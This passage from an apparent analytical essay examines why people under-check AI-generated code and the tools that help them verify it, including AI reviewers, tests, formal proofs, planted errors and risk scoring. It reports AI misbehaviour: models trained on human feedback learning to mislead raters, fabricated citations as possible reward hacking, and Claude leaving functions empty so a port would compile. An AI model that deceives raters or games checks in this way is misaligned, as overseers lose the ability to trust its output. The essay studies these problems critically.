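Later work has weakened the conclusion that ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found that, on the reading task, it had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it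 could still learn to write answers that sounded correct.

When the critics supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They saw no sign of the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The pattern also didn't appear when they kept the newer model and cut the passages again, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They re-ran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study.

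The original researchers defend their design in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argue that people with limited time can't check long articles either, so a reward model without the passage imitates realistic supervision. This fairly describes a hurried rater, but a developer who wanted accurate answers would have good reason to give raters more time or easier sources to check. The critique weakens the programming result less. About a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

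The measurements of people remain valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. It is less clear how often normal training produces such models, and the ones they trained were far weaker than those of late 2026. Even the critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

#### What raters miss and developers don't see

A more recent case concerns citations, which are easy to count but much harder to look up. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that language models' rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before the training that turns them into assistants and 56.7% after it. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in models that had been through this training, but generally not in models before it. An automatic judge that used only surface features of the citations preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the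 time, largely because they cited more.

This would be expected if raters had rewarded citations without opening them, but a model that has simply learned to follow instructions might also invent a source when asked for one. The first explanation also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. Naboulsi concludes that this explanation is possible but unproven, because the study didn't vary the reward during training.

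Developers may also find it hard to tell when raters have been careless. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. On some trials, Wu secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the time. This suggests that a rater's explanation is poor evidence of how they made the choice. It doesn't prove that they chose carelessly, since someone can compare two texts carefully without memorising either.

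Wu then trained reward models on ratings with some preferences deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% of them lowered the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points in one of the models tested. Reversals did much more damage when they affected the pairs that were hardest to tell apart, which also take the most attention to judge. In the audit example, this corresponds to a low t. A rater who guesses on the hard pairs does the most harm, and the developer is unlikely to notice it from the accuracy measure.

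### Colleagues who review AI-written changes

An engineer who uses AI to write a change saves time, but a colleague then has one more change to review. The engineer has little reason to consider the colleague's time when deciding whether to generate another change, just as users in the earlier examples had little reason to consider other people's losses.

Having a reviewer can also lead authors to check less. In the base example with a 15% chance of an error, an author working alone expects a 10-minute check to save 16.5 minutes, so the author makes it. If a colleague will catch half of whatever errors remain, and the author will spend the usual 20 minutes repairing each one caught, the author's own check saves only 8.25 minutes on average. That is less than the check takes, so the author skips it. The chance that an error gets through is 7.5% in both cases, so the company has moved the check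 from the author to the colleague without gaining accuracy.

The colleague then has to find errors in code that nobody has read. If the colleague assumes the author has checked it, they will underestimate the error rate and may skip the check too. Both people would be acting sensibly on what they believed, but the change would go into the product unread.

Honeycomb, the software company with a backlog of changes awaiting review, must review code because of the controls it follows for SOC 2, a standard for auditing how companies protect customers' data. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow there, told LeadDev that people who review code all day get tired and start "stamping" everything. A rule can require an approval for every change, but an auditor can't tell from the record how carefully the reviewer checked it.

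Fong-Jones also said that Honeycomb's platform teams experiment with AI more than its product teams, partly because they can easily confirm whether a change to the infrastructure has worked. A change to the user interface is much harder to validate. The checking inequality would predict this difference if teams consider the effort of review before generating code. But the platform teams are also expected to try out AI, while the product teams are expected to deliver features.

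#### When producing work gets cheaper than verifying it

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this problem to a whole economy. They compare the cost of automating each task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls as computing power grows. For verification, they propose:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is how long it takes to find out whether a piece of work is good. It may be milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a bad investment. The cost of verification rises with the delay because the verifier remains answerable until the outcome is known. Experienced people can anticipate the outcome, which lowers the cost, but they are paid more.

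Each task also has a verification budget, the most anyone will pay to have it verified. For example, with a budget of 20, a wage of 10 and experience of 5, in arbitrary units, people can afford to verify work with a feedback delay of less than 10. Work with a longer delay falls into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone" if machines can do it cheaply. Firms have a reason to use such work unverified because they get the output while others bear part of the risk.

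In the model, the resulting harm is the amount of work agents do, multiplied by the share nobody can afford to verify and by how far the agents depart from what people want. With 100 units of work, 40% of it unverifiable and a departure of 10%, the harm is 4 units. If the work triples and the unverifiable share rises to 60%, the harm is 18. Stronger liability would raise the verification budget by making firms bear more of the loss. In the example above, if the budget doubled to 40, firms could afford to verify work with a delay of up to 20.

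Experience may also decline. In the model, people gain it by doing routine work, which machines take over first. If half of that work disappears and no other practice replaces it, experience eventually falls by half, and so does the longest delay at which verification is still feasible. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, a summary for MIT's business school, Murray mentions a 16% fall in employment among younger workers in roles exposed to AI. That fits the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that reviewers have become less skilled.

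The paper's main result, that machines' ability to produce work will grow faster than people's ability to verify it, depends heavily on its assumptions. The model assumes that computing power can grow without limit, while verification depends on human experience. Catalini and colleagues also count a check as production once it becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass a test, so verification is by definition the part that nobody has automated. The paper explains how a shortage of reviewers' attention could arise, but it doesn't estimate these quantities for code review, so it doesn't show how severe the shortage is.

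Its treatment of delay also fits firms better than employees. A firm may remain liable for years, but an engineer who approves a change may have left by the time anyone finds a flaw. A longer delay therefore lowers the chance, t in the audit example, that the reviewer bears the consequences of the mistake. Reviewers may have the least reason to look for the errors that cost the firm most to verify.

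### People who approve an agent's actions

Coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. This obliges the user to review the agent's actions, usually without pay and while suffering from at least some of the mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

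A high approval rate doesn't by itself show neglect. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Approving commands unread can also be sensible. Suppose a reviewer takes five seconds to read each command and catches half of the dangerous ones, and each catch saves 220 minutes. Reading is then worthwhile only if more than about one command in 1,300 is dangerous. If each catch saves 2,400 minutes, the threshold is about one in 14,000.

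#### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

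Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and would be a good use of attention if problems are easy to notice and reverse. The attention investment model also predicts that people will approve more automatically after a run of good results. The rise in interruptions is harder to explain as neglect, since a user who had stopped watching would have less reason to interrupt.

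Not every interruption is a sign of oversight, however. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they step in with context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The figures don't show how many problems passed without an interruption, either.

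What users choose to scrutinise is better evidence for a change of strategy. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to perform individual actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session but only 20% of those about how to do it. A mistake in the plan can spoil everything that follows, so reading a plan has a larger expected payoff than reading one command. Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds, not because they found an error.

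#### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous requests. It paid 1,053 testers, recruited through a research company, to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made that check the default for many users in place of manual approval.

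This looks much more like neglect than a change of strategy. The testers could see the command and could have refused it in seconds. The fall from 17% to 5% fits both growing trust and fatigue, but neither explains why most testers approved the command even early on. However, they had little to lose because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so the model would predict less care. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agent run for longer, so it has an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

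When an action can't be undone, stepping in later can't replace approving it beforehand. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each. If the same rate applied there, and the actions were independent, about a quarter of sessions would include at least one irreversible action. A user who relies on interrupting the agent would have to notice the problem before it took that action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

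The figures suggest that users have moved their attention from single commands to plans and to how the work is going, which may be sensible. But many still approve permission requests without checking them, and those approvals provide very little protection.

### What an approval shows

An approval is evidence that code is correct only to the extent that the reviewer would have been less likely to approve it if it were wrong. Suppose that 15% of changes contain an error. Approval by a reviewer who catches half of the errors and raises no false alarms lowers the chance of an error to about 8%, while approval by one who didn't look leaves it at 15%. A manager who thinks the two kinds of reviewer are equally likely should put the chance of an error in an approved change at about 12%.

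A second approval adds little if both reviewers catch the same errors, even when both have read every line. Testing code after running it likewise adds little if the tests catch only the errors that running it already revealed.

Judging by the results of Anthropic's test, approval of a single command is worth even less. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and people approve 86% of the dangerous commands and nearly all of the safe ones, almost nine in every 10,000 approved commands are dangerous, compared with ten in 10,000 before review. Anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard needs to know what share of dangerous commands reviewers catch, which approval records don't contain.

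An approval records who accepted the change, which can matter even if the approval is weak evidence about the code. An employer or a court can use the record to trace an error to a person, which gives the reviewer a reason to check the code. But the record can also make reviewers answerable for errors they had neither the time nor the information to find.

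## Ways to make checking cheaper or more rewarding

Checking code is more worthwhile when it takes less attention, finds more errors or saves the checker more trouble, or when the code is more likely to be wrong. The Oregon State group's surprise-explain-reward method was partly meant to change users' beliefs about these factors. Most later tools are meant to change the factors themselves.

### Showing what the code does

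A programmer who reads code has to work out what it would do with real data. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a tool could take over that work. The tool, a Python editor called LEAP, runs the code as the user edits it and shows the variables' values next to each line. Of 17 programmers, mostly students, eight used these live values. The other nine had to run the code themselves and add print statements to see what happened inside it.

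Everyone had ten minutes for each of two tasks and chose among five AI suggestions per task. One task was to find the most frequent pair of letters in a string, settling ties alphabetically, and none of the suggestions was correct. The other was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the suggestions were correct.

All six failures to judge the suggestions correctly came from people without live values. In three of them, the programmer gave a wrong answer to the letter task and believed it was right. In the other three, the programmer ran out of time on the dog task while still deciding which suggestion to trust. The difference on either task alone could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Across both tasks, five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had them. That difference is less likely to be chance (p = 0.03), but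 the researchers had not planned to count this way.

The evidence is clearer that the live values changed how people checked. On the dog task, people with live values spent 14% of their time reading the suggestions, compared with 30% for people without them, and reported less effort and frustration. The attention investment model predicts this when one kind of check gets easier. The letter task showed no clear reduction in effort. LEAP also needs a complete program and a small example to run it on, and it can't show what the code would do with data the user hasn't thought of.

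End-user programmers may need more than values to check generated code. Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) call any tool that helps a person double-check AI output a co-audit tool. Their paper, *Co-audit*, describes two that they built for spreadsheets at Microsoft. One translates the generated code back into numbered steps in plain English, which the user can edit. The other, ColDeco, splits a calculation into intermediate columns and groups the rows that the code handles in the same way. If a formula for people's initials fails for anyone without a middle name, those rows form their own group. A user with 300 rows can then look at one row from each group.

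Gordon and colleagues recommend that such tools direct users to the most likely errors and be worth the time users spend on them each week. They also warn that people may rely on the tools too much. Their paper proposes principles and doesn't measure how many more errors people find with the tools.

### AI reviewers

A second AI system can also review the code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this at OpenAI, which trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and were asked to confirm that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The critics still caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

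The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from a critic's comments reported fewer of these than the critic alone did, and caught about as many real bugs. They contributed more by filtering the critic's comments, which they often deleted, than by adding their own.

#### Which findings to show

By late 2025, OpenAI was reviewing all its own code changes automatically. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that a finding is worth showing to a developer when this quantity is positive:

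P(correct) × cost saved − cost of verifying the finding − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

This closely resembles the version of the checking inequality that allows for false alarms. Suppose a finding takes 5 minutes to verify and a false alarm wastes another 20. A finding that could save 220 minutes is then worth showing if it has more than about a 10% chance of being correct, but one that could save only 20 minutes needs a chance of about 63%. OpenAI chose to miss some bugs to raise fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that wastes their time.

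Companies and researchers measure the quality of these findings in different ways. At OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers in 300 open-source projects adopted only 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, well below the rate for human reviewers. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of their AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. These figures are compatible because a developer can ignore a finding without marking it as incorrect. None of them measures how many errors the reviewers missed.

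#### How many errors they miss

In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang measured how often AI reviewers miss errors (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*). Three Claude models reviewed 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites, at three levels of effort. All the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, but stronger tests and a recheck of the results showed that 55 were wrong. The best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes, and the worst accepted 78%. Most settings rejected between 6% and 9% of the correct changes.

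Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three, did about as well at medium effort as at high effort. At medium effort, it caught 53% of the wrong changes for less than ten cents per review. If the AI reviewer did as well in the base example, and each false alarm wasted 20 minutes, using it would save attention whenever more than about 1% of scripts contained an error, compared with 9% for the person's own 10-minute check.

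AI reviewers do much better when the errors are less well hidden. The six reviewers tested in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) accepted only about 1% of incorrect programs. They rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked to explain the verdict and propose a fix. Some of these rejections may have been justified, because some programs labelled correct had real defects.

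Whether the reviewer knows what the code is for also matters. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude always found textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years. Without a specification, its detection rate for bugs that broke a field-specific rule ranged from 0% to 100%. In all five reviews of a function that estimates interest rates between known points, Claude objected to a harmless assumption about sorting and missed that the estimation method was wrong. A human reviewer without the specification might miss this too, but a user who knows the field could supply the rule.

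#### Whether people then check less

When Tufano and colleagues gave developers a code review written by ChatGPT, the developers kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly looked at the places it mentioned. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but did not find more of the serious ones. The reviews didn't save time, even when the researchers supplied one that identified every planted problem, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

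Automated help can lengthen a review if it gives reviewers more to check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta of an AI system that turned reviewers' comments into proposed fixes. Reviewers who saw the fixes took longer because they felt responsible for checking those as well. Meta then showed the fixes only to the code's author and collapsed them for reviewers, and the delay disappeared.

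The checking inequality predicts that people will often let an AI review replace their own. At a 15% chance of an error, a user in the base example should make the 10-minute check. If an AI reviewer as good as Opus at medium effort approves the script first, the chance falls to about 8%, and the user should skip the check. Out of 1,000 scripts, about 71 errors would get past the AI reviewer alone, compared with 75 past the user alone. Replacing the user's check with the AI's therefore saves the user a great deal of attention but makes the code hardly any safer. If both checked and their misses were independent, about 35 errors would get through.

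That substitution is reasonable if the user knows how much the AI reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may take a clean review as a guarantee of safety. OpenAI reports fewer bug fixes after changes are merged, though it gives no figures. This suggests that the reviewer has helped overall.

### Tests instead of reading

Tests can check far more code than anyone could read. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, and the Rust version is longer. Reading just the Zig version once, at 400 lines an hour, would take over 1,300 hours, or nearly eight months of full-time work.

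Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains how he became confident enough to adopt the rewrite. Bun already had many tests written in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner didn't delete or skip any tests, and he confirmed that they were really running before he merged the code.

Two AI reviewers also examined each change. They were told to assume it was wrong, and they did not see the reasoning of the Claude instance that wrote it. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original, but focused mostly on whether the process worked. He translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448, which is prospecting in Blackwell's sense. When Claude made code compile by leaving functions empty, he changed the reviewers' instructions instead of repairing each function by hand.

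The port still broke at least 19 things that had worked before. Most of these regressions came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. One necessary step, for example, sat inside a debugging statement that Rust leaves out of the finished program. Sumner has since fixed all 19 and says the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one, though he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. Users may yet find more regressions. But 19 is a small number for a change of this size, and someone reading every line could easily have missed errors that look correct in both languages.

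Few people who generate code have this much help. Bun's developers had an old version that showed what the new one should do, and tests they had spent years writing. Someone who asks for a new program has neither, and even existing tests can be too weak. Shen and colleagues report that stronger tests reject 18.6% of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark whose tests people had screened for fairness.

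Stronger tests can also be too strict. Developers wrote the stronger tests for that benchmark partly with a language model and based them on the official fixes. For 32 of the 55 changes that Shen and colleagues counted as wrong, the original request may not have required what the test checked. Some of the AI reviewers' apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct decisions. To tell whether the code or the test is wrong, someone must first decide what the program should do.

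### Proof instead of tests

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a precise specification, so it can cover every case, including those no one thought to test. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineering researcher, argues that AI-generated code needs such proofs. In *AI for software engineering* (2025), he repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's calculation that a program with 1,000 parts, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being correct, has only a 37% chance of being entirely correct.

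A successful proof shows that the code meets its specification, as long as the proof tool works, but it doesn't show that the specification is what anyone wanted. For example, a payroll program could provably follow a rule that leaves the part of a shift after midnight unpaid. In the inequality, the detection rate is close to 100% for errors in the code and zero for errors in the specification.

Checking the specification may take less attention than checking the code, but often not much less. Meyer considers requirements about as hard to write as programs, and says people rarely get either right on the first try. He proposes that AI write both the specification and the code, a little at a time, while a proof tool compares them and people apply their judgement. But the specification and the code can then share a mistake, as with AI-written assertions, and the proof will still succeed.

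Proof therefore makes most sense where errors would do serious harm and the requirement is easy to state, such as that a program must never reveal one customer's records to another. Meyer himself accepts that mistakes are tolerable in casual software, such as a script for a dance club.

### Planted errors

Better tools won't help much if the reviewer has nothing to gain from using them. In the earlier audit example, the penalty had to exceed 4,000 minutes because errors were rare and the employer caught few of those that got through. The employer can address both problems by planting errors. If one change in five contains a planted error, and the employer records whether the reviewer catches each one, checking is worthwhile when 0.2 × 0.5 × F > 10, so a penalty above 100 minutes is enough.

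Rewarding reviewers for each planted error they find would give them the same incentive as penalizing them by the same amount for each one they miss. It would also be fairer to careful reviewers, who still miss some. Either method works only if reviewers can't tell which changes contain planted errors.

Planted errors also let the employer measure how many errors a reviewer catches, which approval records don't show. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The code changes weren't getting smaller, and approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period. The study attributes this to habituation, but the reviewers may also have learned that the agents' code was usually good. If they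 still caught planted errors at the same rate, habituation would be a less likely explanation.

The measurement would be rough at first. A reviewer who has caught 10 out of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 30% to 70%. If one in every five changes contains a planted error, a reviewer has to check 100 changes to encounter 20 of them.

Other inspection work provides some support. Airport X-ray machines can insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage and immediately alert screeners who miss one. Wolfe's laboratory found that a similar method, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped. The closest evidence from programming comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants improved once they knew their first results, though practice may partly explain the improvement. No known experiment has rewarded code reviewers for catching planted errors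 or penalised them for missing them.

Realistic errors are also hard to produce. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors planted were more severe and harder for people to spot than those ChatGPT made by itself. Reviewers who practise on unrealistic errors may learn to look in the wrong places. Someone also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before the code goes into use.

### Review by risk

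Reviewers can find more errors in the same time if they know which code is most likely to contain them. Meta's RADAR system sorts code changes by risk, approves many of the safest automatically and sends the riskier ones to people. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. One part estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, such as a failure in a live service. For example, by flagging 10% of changes, it can catch 60% of those that cause incidents.

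Suppose the score works equally well for the errors in the base example, where five of 100 changes contain an error. A user who can't tell which changes are riskier should check none. With the score, three of the five errors are among the ten riskiest changes, so each of those has a 30% chance of containing an error. Checking those ten takes 100 minutes and saves an expected 330 minutes. The error rate among the other 90 is about 2%, so the user should still skip them. Sorting by risk therefore increases checking by someone who would otherwise do none, and reduces it for someone who has to check everything.

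Changes that RADAR reviewed caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and Meta reversed them a third as often. This is weaker evidence for automatic approval than it looks, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. If the score flags 10% of changes, and these include 60% of the changes that cause incidents, the unflagged changes will cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged ones, even if nobody reviews any of them. To find out what review adds, Meta would have to randomly assign some changes of similar risk to human reviewers.

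A Swedish trial randomly assigned women to breast cancer screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each woman's mammograms for risk and marked suspicious areas. It sent most of the mammograms to one radiologist and the highest-risk ones to two. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that, among about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two readers, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer.

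These results show that directing attention by risk can save time without causing people to miss more. They don't show that people can stop looking at low-risk cases, because a radiologist still read every woman's images, whereas RADAR lets some code through without human review. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the effect came from sorting cases by risk and how much from the marks. Risk scores are also easier to test in cancer screening than in code review, because doctors learn about many of the cancers they missed when patients fall ill. A software company may never connect a customer's lost data to the change that caused it.

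### Matching the remedy to the cause

The right remedy depends on why errors get through.

| Why errors get through | More likely to help | Less likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Checking takes too much attention | Live values, existing tests, review by risk | Reminders to be careful |
| Reviewers read the code but don't see the error | Tests, a specification, an AI reviewer with different blind spots | More time for the same kind of reading |
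| Users underestimate the chance of an error | Feedback on planted errors | A clean AI review without its miss rate |
| Other people bear the loss | Rewards for planted errors, automatic checks | Telling the user the true error rate |
| People don't think of checking | Checks that start automatically | A quicker check that the user has to start |

Even a remedy that suits the cause can lead people to generate more code, and reviewers already have trouble keeping up. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), code output per engineer at the company rose 200% in a year, and many changes got only a quick skim. Shen and colleagues cite a study of 806 open-source projects that began using the coding agent Cursor. Lines added rose 281% in the first month, but the increase faded after two months.

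Someone with 100 minutes a week for checking can check ten scripts at 10 minutes each. If they generate only those ten, 15% of scripts contain an error, and a check catches half the errors, then 0.75 errors a week get through. A new tool then halves the time a check takes, and each check still catches half the errors, so they can check twenty scripts. If this encourages them to generate forty, 1.5 errors get through in the twenty they check and 3 in the twenty they don't. The total is now 4.5 errors a week, six times as many as before.

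The user may still be better off with four times as many scripts, but the people affected by the errors may not be. Making checking easier reduces the number of errors only if output grows more slowly than the capacity to check it. Meta limits how many changes each automated source can put into use through RADAR each day, and permanently blocks some sources that have caused incidents. A smaller team could stop generating changes when too many are waiting for review, but it would have to give up some of the output that made the AI attractive.
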